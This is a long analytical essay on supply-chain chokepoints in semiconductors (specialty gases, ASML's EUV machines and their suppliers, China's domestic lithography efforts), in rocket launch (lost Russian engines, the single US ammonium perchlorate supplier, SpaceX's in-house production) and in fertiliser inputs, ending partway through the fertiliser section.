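Some of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain are also the cheapest inputs. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), by Chris Miller and Carl Jackson for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that specialty gases and chemicals are a roughly $5 billion industry. The chip industry that depends on them has grown to about $1 trillion, so they cost around half a cent per dollar of chips. By comparison, equipment makers sold $135.1 billion of chipmaking machinery in 2025 (SEMI, 2026).

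Fabs use these gases to deposit metals, etch patterns and clean the machines between wafers. Miller and Jackson find that production of the gases most important to leading-edge chips is heavily concentrated, and they worry particularly about China's leverage. The dependence often begins with mining. Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride to deposit the tungsten connections inside a chip, and China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten. It also mines more than half of the world's fluorspar, the usual source of the fluorine in etching and cleaning gases.

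Other gases are by-products, so their supply depends on unrelated industries. Neon, which fills the lasers in many lithography machines, comes from air-separation units at steelworks. Before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian firms purified about half the neon chipmakers used. Helium comes mostly from natural gas. The US government classed it as critical for semiconductors in October 2026, after the Iran war made Qatari supplies hard to obtain (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

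Small markets attract few suppliers because, as Young argued, specialised equipment has to get enough use to pay for itself. Suppose a gas has world sales of $100 million a year and a purification plant costs $150 million. One producer can recover its investment in a reasonable time. A second producer would have to share those sales and would probably start a price war that neither could afford.

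The customers have little reason to help a second supplier either. A chipmaker with sales of $10 billion a year might spend $50 million on these gases. A 10% discount from a new supplier would save it $5 million, less than five hours of sales. One contaminated delivery could easily cost more. So chipmakers tend to stay with a supplier that works, and a newcomer with a good, cheaper product may still not find a buyer.

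Miller and Jackson think it is unrealistic for the United States to become self-sufficient in chips. They recommend buying from more countries, stockpiling minerals, investing in selected capacity and qualifying second suppliers before a crisis. Qualifying suppliers early looks like especially good value, because testing causes most of the delay in switching gases.

### Counting the weak points

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, found more than 50 points in the chain where a single region held over 65% of the world market (*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, 2021).

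If 50 essential points each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. But a region with 65% of a market may contain several competing firms, and the count of 50 doesn't include stocks or how fast other regions could expand production. Some of the 50 points are probably harmless, while dependence on some sole suppliers is much riskier than a 65% share implies.

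Hillrichs and Wölfl provide the closest newer equivalent, using trade data for 2022. They divide chip-related goods into 72 categories: 16 kinds of material, 29 of equipment and 27 of finished chip. About 70 countries took part in this trade, worth $1.2 trillion, but only nine were consistently among the top three suppliers of chips, materials or equipment. China, Taiwan and South Korea accounted for about half of finished-chip exports. The United States, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were net exporters of equipment.

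The two studies measure different things, so they can't show whether the chain as a whole has become more concentrated since 2021. The 72 trade categories are also too broad to reveal every chokepoint.

Ten countries each supplied at least 5% of US chip imports in 2023, but production of the early inputs is far more concentrated, according to the Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry*.

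Counts also depend on whether they use the location of a supplier's headquarters or its factories. American chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year, 95% of it from companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan. Only 68% of these inputs are made in those places, according to an SIA report of October 9, 2026, described in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). A supplier's headquarters matter for the risk of an export ban by its government, but the location of its factories matters more for the risk of an earthquake or a blockade.

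The SIA report is probably also the study behind *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), which the news site Semafor published three days later. Ruberry reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers originates in China, along with about 90% of the rare earths they need. Five percent of $27 billion is about $1.4 billion. Whether this reliance is manageable depends on how much of that sum goes to materials such as tungsten compounds and how much to ordinary parts that other countries could soon replace.

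### Older chips have different weak points

Most kinds of chip are very different from Nvidia's processors. A modern car may contain 3,000 chips, which run everything from fuel injection to the radio. Many of them measure or control electric current and are made with technology that was new ten or twenty years ago. The same company often designs and makes them. Hillrichs and Wölfl found that production of these chips is also more spread out, with the United States, Germany and Japan challenging the Asian leaders in power chips and sensors.

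The shortage of 2021 was particularly severe for older chips. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and by the time demand for cars recovered in late 2020, chipmakers had committed their capacity to consumer electronics, according to the Hoover Institution. A fire in Japan, a drought in Taiwan and a storm in Texas worsened the shortage. Haramboure and colleagues cite an estimate that the lost car production reduced Germany's GDP by 1.5% in the first nine months of 2021.

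The main problem with making the most advanced chips is that very few companies know how. Many companies can make twenty-year-old designs, but few want to build a factory for them because existing fabs paid off their machines long ago and sell at prices a new one could not match. Spare capacity for these older chips is therefore scarce. Switching suppliers is also slow because car companies require much stricter testing than makers of consumer electronics do. In 2025, a dispute over control of the Dutch firm Nexperia left carmakers short of chips that cost a few cents each.

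China is the main exception to the reluctance to build. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, expected subsidies to help China add almost half of all new capacity for older chips over the following three to five years. Chip suppliers told the bureau that this expansion was starting to push down prices. The extra factories could make another shortage like that of 2021 less likely, but if low prices force competitors elsewhere to close, customers will depend more heavily on China.

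## The machines that make the machines

China's new fabs for older chips, like most fabs elsewhere, mainly use machinery from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Production equipment is a separate layer of the supply chain, with its own suppliers and waiting lists. The hardest machine to replace is probably the one only ASML makes, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

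ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 records sales of 327 lithography machines, 48 of them EUV. The EUV machines brought in about €11.6 billion, or roughly €240 million each, up from about €190 million in 2024. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* attributes the higher price mostly to a newer model that processes 220 wafers an hour instead of 160.

### Inside an EUV machine

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is

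CD = k1 · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k1 depends on the process. In a single exposure, k1 can't go below about 0.25. With k1 at 0.3, the main types of machine compare as follows:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
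| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

An immersion machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA). Chipmakers can use it to make chips of the 7 nm generation by exposing the same layer several times, but the extra steps cost money and cause more defects.

EUV light comes from molten tin. A generator fires 50,000 tin droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, only about 2% is left (0.7^11), so the source has to be very powerful.

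The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which is also a mirror, and shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer. Tables called stages carry the mask and wafer, accelerating hard and then holding their position to within nanometres. A temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can affect the result.

The Fab's *There Is No Plan B*, a chapter of an unsigned online history of chipmaking, traces the main parts to a few firms in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Most of the equipment for making and checking masks is Japanese.

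| Part or task | Main makers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Tin-droplet light source | Cymer, owned by ASML | San Diego |
| Drive laser | Trumpf | Ditzingen, Germany |
| Mirrors | Zeiss SMT | Oberkochen, Germany |
| Glass for the mirrors | Schott | Mainz, Germany |
| Wafer stages | VDL ETG | Eindhoven, Netherlands |
| Blank masks | Hoya, AGC | Japan |
| Writing the mask pattern | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare | Austria, Japan |
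| Mask inspection | Lasertec | Japan |
| Coating and developing wafers | Tokyo Electron | Japan |

Fabs also need machines that inspect the printed wafers, many of them from the American company KLA.

ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 counts 5,100 suppliers, but only about 900 provide parts for its products. About 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside the company. Many parts have only one supplier, because EUV components are so specialised that paying two firms to develop them rarely makes economic sense. Zeiss's capacity to make optics limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML says that if Zeiss couldn't make them for a prolonged period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

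### Why there is only one maker

Development cost is the obvious explanation. ASML spent about €23 billion on research and development between 2019 and 2025, and its two largest customers accounted for 38% of its sales in 2025. A rival would have to spend heavily for years to win over a handful of buyers.

But the market may now be large enough for two established makers. In 2025, ASML spent 14% of its revenue on research and made an operating profit of 35%. If two identical firms split the market and each did all of ASML's research, with prices and other costs per machine unchanged, each would spend 29% of its revenue on research and make an operating profit of 20%. Competition would push prices down and reduce that profit, but a newcomer's main difficulty is staying in business for the decades before it has a machine to sell.

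ASML introduced its current line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, after roughly two decades of work. A newcomer would struggle to get the help it had. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed in 2012 to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research. ASML bought Cymer for about €1.95 billion and later paid €1 billion for a 24.9% stake in Zeiss's chip-optics business, with another €760 million for Zeiss's research and equipment.

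Politics also helped leave ASML without a competitor. According to The Fab, in 1999 the US government admitted ASML, but not its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon, to a research consortium that owned much of the early EUV technology. Nikon continued by itself and gave up around 2014. With different politics, there might have been two makers of EUV machines.

A new company also can't quickly buy the skill. ASML reports that engineers with the right expertise are scarce, seldom come from other industries and need longer to train as the machines get more complex. When Intel received the first High-NA machine in late 2023, about 250 ASML engineers needed six months to install it. Much of what they know isn't written in any manual. It can be taught, since 52% of ASML's employees have been there for less than five years, but a new company lacks the longer-serving employees who can teach it.

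### Chips control the machines that make chips

The lithography machines used to make chips are themselves full of chips, which time the laser pulses, steer the stages and correct errors. Chipmakers also need powerful computers to work out what pattern to put on a mask, because light blurs the image.

The number of chips involved is small. Suppose, using rough, invented figures, that a lithography machine contains 10,000 chips and that 600 of them fit on a wafer. Making them takes about 17 wafers. If each wafer passes through lithography 50 times, that is 850 exposures, or less than four hours' work for a machine that handles 220 wafers an hour.

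The variety of chips is a bigger problem, because one missing type can delay the whole machine. In late 2021, the American toolmaker Applied Materials was short of certain chips for its machines, while its customers were waiting for those machines to relieve a chip shortage.

A circular supply chain like this is harder to restart than a linear one. If a mine, a smelter and a factory all stop, the mine can reopen first, then the smelter, then the factory. When toolmakers need chips and chipmakers need tools, neither can restart first without stocks or surviving machines. Recovery may also take several rounds. Suppose a disaster left 5% of the world's fabs and toolmakers, and each two-year round of making chips, then tools, then more chips doubled capacity. Full recovery would take more than four rounds, or nearly nine years. If the toolmakers had survived intact, with enough capacity to re-equip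 every fab at once, it would take one round.

If ASML closed, chip production would be unlikely to stop completely, because old equipment lasts. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so fabs could keep making chips at least until they ran out of spare parts and service engineers. Algon, a blogger, reports a senior chip architect's guess that the closure would probably cause a recession but wouldn't doom the industry, and that another company might catch up in a decade or two. This is one person's opinion, reported secondhand, but losing ASML would indeed stop the industry from expanding long before it stopped production.

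Chipmaking machines need chips, but these can be older ones. Most of the chips that control an EUV machine can be made without EUV, just as earlier lithography machines ran on chips that already existed.

Going back to older machines isn't easy either. ASML introduced the PAS 5500 in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still working. But some of their electronics are obsolete, suppliers are withdrawing support, and the engineers who understand them are retiring. For about ten years, ASML has been redesigning components, recovering lost documentation and reverse-engineering its own product so that the machines can run until at least 2035. It has had to do this even though it is still in business and still has many of its original suppliers.

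### Machine tools, bearings and valves

Trumpf could build the EUV laser because it had spent decades making lasers that cut sheet metal. Its older business is machine tools, which are the lathes, mills, grinders and laser cutters that shape parts for other machines, including more machine tools. Machine tools also cut turbine blades for aircraft, pump housings for rockets and gears for tractors.

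A modern machine tool moves its cutter with ball screws, threaded shafts on which rolling balls convert a motor's rotation into smooth straight movement. NSK and THK of Japan, HIWIN of Taiwan and Bosch Rexroth of Germany make them. Bearings come from companies such as SKF of Sweden, Schaeffler of Germany and Timken of the United States. Fanuc of Japan and Siemens are leading suppliers of the electronic controllers, which contain chips, so machine tools are part of the chip loop too.

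These parts have more suppliers than EUV mirrors because they have far more buyers. Makers of cars, aircraft and farm machinery need bearings, while Zeiss makes its EUV mirrors for a single customer. Fewer companies make the finest grades, and buyers in different industries compete for those grades when they run short.

Precision bearings were severely tested as a chokepoint in 1943, when American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production. Germany had stocks, dispersed its factories, bought from Sweden and redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings, a product that many engineers understood.

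Valves for chipmaking are a more worrying case because they have to handle corrosive chemicals without shedding particles, and few firms can make them well enough. In mid-2022, TSMC sent a team to Japan to ask why equipment was late. One toolmaker, Screen, listed valves, tubes, pumps and plastic containers that it couldn't get. Only two companies, Chemours of the United States and Daikin of Japan, supplied one of the plastics in these parts. Rotarex of Luxembourg had close to 80% of the market for ultra-pure gas-cylinder valves and made them only there. Some executives thought a new entrant would need 10 to 20 years to obtain all the certifications.

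Basic mechanical precision is much easier to recreate. In the nineteenth century, machinists learned to make accurate flat surfaces without a flat surface to start from, by comparing three metal plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots. They could then use those plates to build better lathes. Making an EUV mirror has no comparable shortcut, and it requires measuring instruments that Zeiss had to invent along with the mirror.

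### China's attempt to copy the equipment chain

China is the best test of whether one country can reproduce this layer. Export controls keep it from buying EUV machines and some immersion machines, and it has the money and engineers to try to build its own. Its national fund for the whole chip industry has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014.

Chinese chip equipment makers are weakest in lithography. The Chinese fabs that make chips of the 7 nm generation use ASML's immersion lithography machines. Chinese companies are much further along in equipment for etching wafers and depositing films. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that they now outsell KLA in those two areas, although this shows little because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment.

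In September 2025, the chipmaker SMIC was testing an immersion-class lithography machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng, according to a Financial Times report described in *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025). In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had begun production. Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna and reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company has delivered the first five and that chipmakers are now testing them.

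Calling five machines "mass production" is an overstatement, since ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that Reuters's source also said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. Much of the public evidence comes from a few anonymous people, and none of it includes figures for reliability or defects.

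EUV is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, and it used parts from older ASML machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate light source with an output of 15 watts in October 2026. Sources in production machines deliver about 500 watts, and ASML has demonstrated 1,000. If throughput were proportional to power, a machine that handles 220 wafers an hour at 500 watts would handle about seven at 15 watts.

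| Goal | Date promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China makes 70% of the chips it uses | 2025 | Missed; the share was about 17% in 2021 |
| Immersion machine from the toolmaker SMEE | End of 2021 | Missed; Aishengna's first five arrived in 2026 |
| About 20 immersion machines a year | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028, or 2030 according to people close to it | None reported |
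| Langdao Silex light source in commercial use | 2029–2031 | 15-watt prototype |

This record supports the sceptics. Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-backed projects need results to show. Even if 90% of Langdao Silex's components are Chinese, as claimed, the other 10% could include the parts that are hardest to make. Lithography also requires photoresist, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

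In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography machines in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) notes that reports of production came about a month later, and that ASML's shares fell by more than 7%. Five machines under test don't refute a forecast about commercial scale, but they make the mid-2030s look late. A more confident reading is that forecasters keep underestimating China.

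Market size also favours China more than the sceptics allow. Chinese customers bought about €9.5 billion of equipment and services from ASML in 2025, slightly more than ASML's worldwide sales in 2017, when it was finishing its first EUV machines for volume production. Export restrictions have given Chinese chipmakers a reason to try domestic machines they would once have rejected as inferior. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) reports that Aishengna started in 2023 with registered capital of only about $1 billion. ASML spends several times that on research every year, but Aishengna is copying a kind of machine that ASML first sold in the mid-2000s, and it can study working examples.

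China will probably have usable immersion machines in quantity within several years, roughly two decades after ASML. Whether it can do the same with EUV is much less certain. Its progress so far has relied on foreign parts and training, so it isn't evidence that a country could rebuild this layer in isolation. The next useful evidence should come in 2027, from whether Aishengna delivers its 20 machines and whether SMIC uses them for chips it sells or keeps them in testing.

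## Rockets: how far one company can make its own parts

SpaceX, the American company that launches most of the world's satellites, has tried to bring much of its supply chain inside one firm, as China is trying to bring a whole equipment supply chain inside one country. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says the company makes about 80% of its new Starship rocket in-house. Most other rocket makers rely much more on outside suppliers, and several lost essential suppliers when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

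### What goes into a rocket

A launch vehicle is mostly tanks and engines. As the tanks empty, a gas has to fill the space to keep up the pressure. The gas is usually helium, which ran short in 2026. Many rockets also carry solid-fuel boosters, which are simple and powerful but cannot be shut down once lit. The satellite on top has its own computers, motors and thrusters.

| Input | Main sources | Choice of supplier |
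|---|---|---|
| Large liquid-fuel engines | Rocket makers and a few engine specialists | Usually one per rocket |
| Aluminium-lithium and nickel alloys | Mills in the United States and Europe | A few |
| Carbon fibre | Japan, the United States, Europe | A few, but often one per certified part |
| Ammonium perchlorate for solid fuel | The United States, France, Japan, India and others | One in the United States |
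| Helium | Natural gas, mainly in the United States and Qatar | Several |
| Radiation-resistant chips | American and European specialists | Usually one per design |
| Rare-earth magnets for motors | China, about 90% | Few outside China |
| Xenon and krypton for thrusters | Very large air-separation plants, many at steelworks | Several, with little output |
| Argon for thrusters | Ordinary air-separation plants | Many |

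Engines are hard to replace because engineers design the rest of the rocket around them. The American rocket Antares first flew with refurbished engines from the Soviet moon programme of the 1960s. After one of these engines exploded in 2014, the rocket's maker switched to a newer Russian engine, the RD-181. The new engine burned the same fuel and was already available, but Antares still took two years to fly again.

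Some materials are scarce because the space industry is a minor customer. In 1988, Avtex Fibers, a struggling textile company in Virginia, shut the plant that made the rayon yarn for the Space Shuttle's booster nozzles. NASA and the Air Force had to pay it to reopen long enough to build up a stock of the yarn.

A company can get around a shortage by changing a design, as SpaceX did with the gas in its satellite thrusters. Electric thrusters push a satellite by firing charged atoms. Xenon works very well because its atoms are heavy and easy to charge, but it makes up only about one part in 11 million of air. SpaceX launched about 3,100 of its Starlink internet satellites in 2025. If each had carried 20 kg of xenon, they would have needed 62 tonnes, roughly the world's annual output. The first Starlinks used krypton instead, and newer ones use argon, which is about 100,000 times as common in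 air as xenon. Argon is harder to charge, so SpaceX had to develop a new thruster for it.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

In 2022, Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was carrying supplies to the International Space Station on its Antares rocket, which had Russian engines and a first stage built in Ukraine. *Northrop Grumman picks Firefly to replace Russian engines on Antares rocket* reports that the company had enough parts for two more rockets and planned to buy three launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 until the new version was ready. The last of the old Antares rockets flew in August 2023.

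Northrop hired another American company, Firefly, to build a new first stage for a version called Antares 330. The partners first aimed to fly it in late 2024. *Northrop Grumman and Firefly's Antares 330 and MLV plans take shape* (Davenport, 2023) put the first flight in mid-2025, and OutRocket's *Cygnus NG-22*, a launch listing updated in November 2026, puts it in 2027. Firefly's own Eclipse rocket uses the same first stage, and Next Spaceflight lists Eclipse's first flight as no earlier than 2027.

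Payload's *Northrop Grumman Says Goodbye to Russian Engines* notes that United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had a similar problem. Its Atlas V rocket uses another Russian engine, the RD-180. Congress began restricting purchases of the engine after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and by 2021 ULA had all the engines it needed in storage. Atlas V was still flying on them at the end of 2025. Its successor, Vulcan, has American engines and first flew in January 2024, several years late.

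Europe lost access to an entire rocket when Russia, two days after invading Ukraine, suspended Soyuz launches from French Guiana and called its staff home. The European Space Agency moved its Euclid telescope and EarthCARE climate satellite to Falcon 9, which also launched four of the EU's Galileo navigation satellites. Europe's new large rocket, Ariane 6, was due by then but first flew in July 2024, four years late and a year after Ariane 5 retired.

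Vega C, a small European rocket made by the Italian company Avio, has a Ukrainian engine in its upper stage. Avio had engines in stock and has kept using them. In December 2022, a Vega C failed because a Ukrainian carbon insert in the nozzle of its solid-fuel second stage wore away too fast. Avio switched to a French-made insert and had to redesign the nozzle after a failed test. Vega C didn't fly again until December 2024.

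| Lost supply | What filled the gap | Replacement | Work began | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares's engines and first stage | Falcon 9 | Antares 330 | 2022 | Planned for 2027 |
| Atlas V's RD-180 engines | Stored engines | Vulcan | About 2014 | January 2024 |
| Soyuz launches for Europe | Falcon 9 | Ariane 6 | 2014 | July 2024 |
| Vega C's upper-stage engine | Stored engines | Vega E | 2010s | Not yet flown |

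Both of the replacements that have flown were about eight years into development when the war began. Antares 330, the only one started after the invasion, will have taken about five years if it flies in 2027. ULA coped well because it had years of warning and could store engines. Europe couldn't stockpile Soyuz launches because it depended on Russian crews as well as Russian hardware. The damage would have been much worse if SpaceX had not had launches to sell.

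### One American source of ammonium perchlorate

Payload describes Antares 330 as entirely American-made. But its upper stage burns solid fuel, so it depends on a chokepoint inside the United States, the supply of ammonium perchlorate. Solid propellant is a mixture of ammonium perchlorate, aluminium powder and a rubbery binder, according to AlixPartners' *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers*. The perchlorate supplies the oxygen and typically makes up about 70% of the propellant's weight. Vulcan's boosters and most American missiles also need it.

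The DoD Inspector General (2020), the US Defense Department's internal auditor, found that the department had only one approved domestic supplier of the grade it uses, American Pacific Corporation (AMPAC). This was still true in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) describes a study in which Govini, a defence software company, called AMPAC a "single point of failure". Govini also found that the two established motor makers, Northrop and L3Harris, share a handful of suppliers for essential inputs, so a missile programme that buys motors from both is less protected than it appears.

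The United States used to have two perchlorate producers. In May 1988, a Nevada plant owned by one of them, American Pacific, blew up, killing two people and injuring hundreds. The company opened a new plant in the Utah desert the following year and bought its rival's perchlorate business in 1998.

The market had become too small for two perchlorate producers. Each Space Shuttle launch burned about 1,000 tonnes of solid propellant, which contained about 700 tonnes of perchlorate, and the Shuttle flew up to nine times a year until it retired in 2011. Missiles are much smaller. AlixPartners reports that production of the GMLRS, an artillery rocket used heavily in Ukraine, is rising from about 6,000 to 14,000 a year. If each rocket holds roughly 100 kg of propellant, 14,000 would need about 980 tonnes of perchlorate, less than two Shuttle launches used.

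The number of solid rocket motor makers also fell, from six to two between 2000 and 2015, according to ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. *Solid Rocket Motors*, a 2017 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites one manufacturer's estimate that its suppliers had fallen from about 5,000 to 1,000 in 20 years. *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cyclical demand among the obstacles to raising production. Two of the CSIS study's three sponsors are newer motor companies that would benefit from more government spending, but the older official reviews describe much the same problem.

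The rebuilding of 1988–89 suggests that an experienced producer can replace a plant in little more than a year, though a newcomer would probably take much longer. *The American Missile Crisis* (Burch, Harrison and Luzsicza) attributes the lack of second suppliers to the small pool of trained workers and the need for environmental and explosives permits and purpose-built equipment.

The government and industry are now investing in the supply of solid rocket motors. In April 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced $27.3 million for PacSci EMC, an Arizona maker of explosive components. This brought the department's recent investments in the solid motor industry to $191 million. Defense Daily's *Defense Bill Provides $500 Million To Add Alternative Solid Rocket Motor Sources* reports that congressional negotiators also agreed to a much larger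 sum for new suppliers. AMPAC is spending $100 million to increase its perchlorate output. AMPAC's expansion should ease shortages, but if the country still has only one producer afterward, an accident there would stop as many programmes as before.

### What SpaceX makes and what it buys

SpaceX avoids the perchlorate problem because Falcon 9 burns kerosene and Starship burns methane, both with liquid oxygen. All three are bulk commodities with many producers.

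SpaceX also makes an unusually large share of its hardware. According to the company, its factory in Hawthorne, California, builds Falcon's stages, the Dragon spacecraft and the engines for both Falcon and Starship. A plant in Redmond, Washington, makes about 70 satellites a week, including their thrusters, solar arrays and lasers. Workers in Florida make Starship's heat-shield tiles, and a plant in Texas that builds Starlink terminals is due to start making solar cells.

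This is roughly what Stigler's theory predicts for a small industry. When SpaceX began in 2002, there were too few launches to support efficient specialists, so a company that wanted cheap parts had to make them. The savings seem to have been large. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing Falcon 9 by the agency's traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX spent about $300 million. The prospectus cites NASA figures that launching a kilogram on the first Falcon 9, in 2010, cost about $2,700, compared with a historical average of $18,500. In-house production probably explains part of that drop, along with a simpler design and looser government supervision. Reuse can't explain it, because SpaceX did not land a booster until 2015.

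Reuse has since reduced the number of parts SpaceX needs. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, and 157 of those flights used a booster that had flown before. Each rocket has nine engines on the booster and one on the upper stage, so without reuse SpaceX would have needed 1,650 engines. It needed about 237: 72 for eight new boosters and 165 for the upper stages, which it can't recover. The fleet of used boosters could also keep launches going for a time if booster production stopped, but a break in upper-stage production would stop launches once the finished stages ran out.

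The other 20% of Starship could still be a serious weakness, as could whatever SpaceX buys for Falcon. It isn't clear whether the 80% refers to cost, weight or number of parts, but in any case a rocket can't launch if it is missing one essential valve. The prospectus warns that some important materials and products come from sole or limited sources, and that late or faulty deliveries have disrupted production before.

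Small suppliers have caused some of the trouble. SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 in June 2015 when a steel strut in the upper stage broke at about a fifth of its rated load. SpaceX blamed the part, but NASA's review also faulted SpaceX for using an industrial-grade component without enough testing or the safety margin its manufacturer recommended. In 2023, the company that made some of Dragon's parachutes was in bankruptcy proceedings, and SpaceX bought it for $2.2 million, a small sum compared with the value of a capsule that can't land safely without parachutes.

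SpaceX depends much more on other companies for chips. It designs some of its own for Starlink, but outside companies manufacture them, and the Franco-Italian firm STMicroelectronics has supplied billions of chips. The Journal of Space Commerce also lists Nvidia as a supplier, after SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed large orders in March 2026. It warns that at least one other relationship it describes is only inferred from the market.

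### Where the dependence goes

Making parts in-house removes some of a company's dependence on suppliers and shifts the rest further up the supply chain. When SpaceX makes an engine from metal that several mills can supply, it doesn't depend on an engine maker or on any single mill. An American rocket company that made its own engines this way before 2022 was not at risk from the loss of Russian engines.

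Chips are different because the inputs are even more specialised than the product. Terafab, a single giant factory that SpaceX plans with Tesla and Intel, would make and package both processors and memory. To make the most advanced chips, it would need EUV machines from ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss, as well as photoresist and specialty gases. SpaceX would depend less on foundries such as TSMC and more on the foundries' own suppliers. Terafab is far from certain. SpaceX says neither partner is obliged to stay in the project, and it expects to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware.

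Starship's propellant is an intermediate case. SpaceX wants to build air-separation and methane-liquefaction plants beside its launch pads because it hopes to fly thousands of times a year. It would then need compressors, natural gas and a lot of electricity, but each of these has several suppliers.

In-house production also concentrates risk geographically. The Hawthorne factory, in the Los Angeles area, makes both Falcon's stages and the engines for two kinds of rocket, and a major earthquake could stop all of it at once. Independent suppliers in different states would be less likely to shut down at the same time.

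SpaceX has become a chokepoint for everyone else. It launched over 80% of the world's mass to orbit in 2025, although much of that was its own Starlink satellites. It also launched 11 of the 12 larger US national security missions that year and all five of NASA's American crew and cargo flights to the space station. In July 2024, a leak in an upper stage grounded Falcon 9 for about two weeks, which did little harm. A grounding as long as Vega C's would leave Northrop's cargo ships and many Western satellites without a launcher, since no other Western rocket has nearly enough spare capacity to replace Falcon 9.

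## Farming: the imported inputs behind high yields

High yields depend on inputs that most countries import, at least in part, even though nearly every country grows crops and farming looks much less concentrated than launching rockets or making chips. World use of chemical and mineral fertilisers has grown almost tenfold in sixty years, according to *NPKGRIDS*, a dataset of fertiliser rates for 173 crops.

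### From natural gas to urea

Farmers mainly buy three nutrients: nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. A western European farmer who wants a heavy wheat crop might apply 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Supplying that nitrogen takes about 390 kg of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser. Making the ammonia for that urea takes roughly 200 cubic metres of natural gas, about a fifth of what a typical British home burns in a year.

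The main reactions, leaving out intermediate steps, are:

- natural gas + steam → hydrogen + carbon dioxide
- hydrogen + nitrogen from the air → ammonia
- ammonia + carbon dioxide → urea + water
- sulphur + oxygen + water → sulphuric acid
- sulphuric acid + phosphate rock → phosphoric acid + gypsum
- phosphoric acid + ammonia → ammonium phosphate

Plants can absorb very little phosphorus from raw rock, so manufacturers use sulphuric acid to make it soluble. The sulphur for the acid comes mostly from refineries and gas plants, which remove it from fuel. Phosphate fertiliser therefore depends on the oil and gas industry as well as on mines. Morocco has most of the world's phosphate rock reserves, but it imports ammonia and sulphur. Potash, the usual source of potassium, is a salt left behind by ancient seas, and companies only have to mine and purify it.

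Persian Gulf countries have cheap gas and plenty of by-product sulphur. The Gulf shares below come from the International Food Policy Research Institute's *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* and mostly cover 2023–25. DAP and MAP are the two common ammonium phosphates.

| Product | Gulf share of world exports | Large exporters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 29% | Trinidad and Tobago, Indonesia |
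| Urea | 36% | Russia, Egypt |
| DAP | 26% | Morocco, China |
| MAP | 13% | Morocco, Russia, China |
| Sulphur | Close to 50% | Canada, Kazakhstan |
| Potash | Negligible | Canada, Russia, Belarus |

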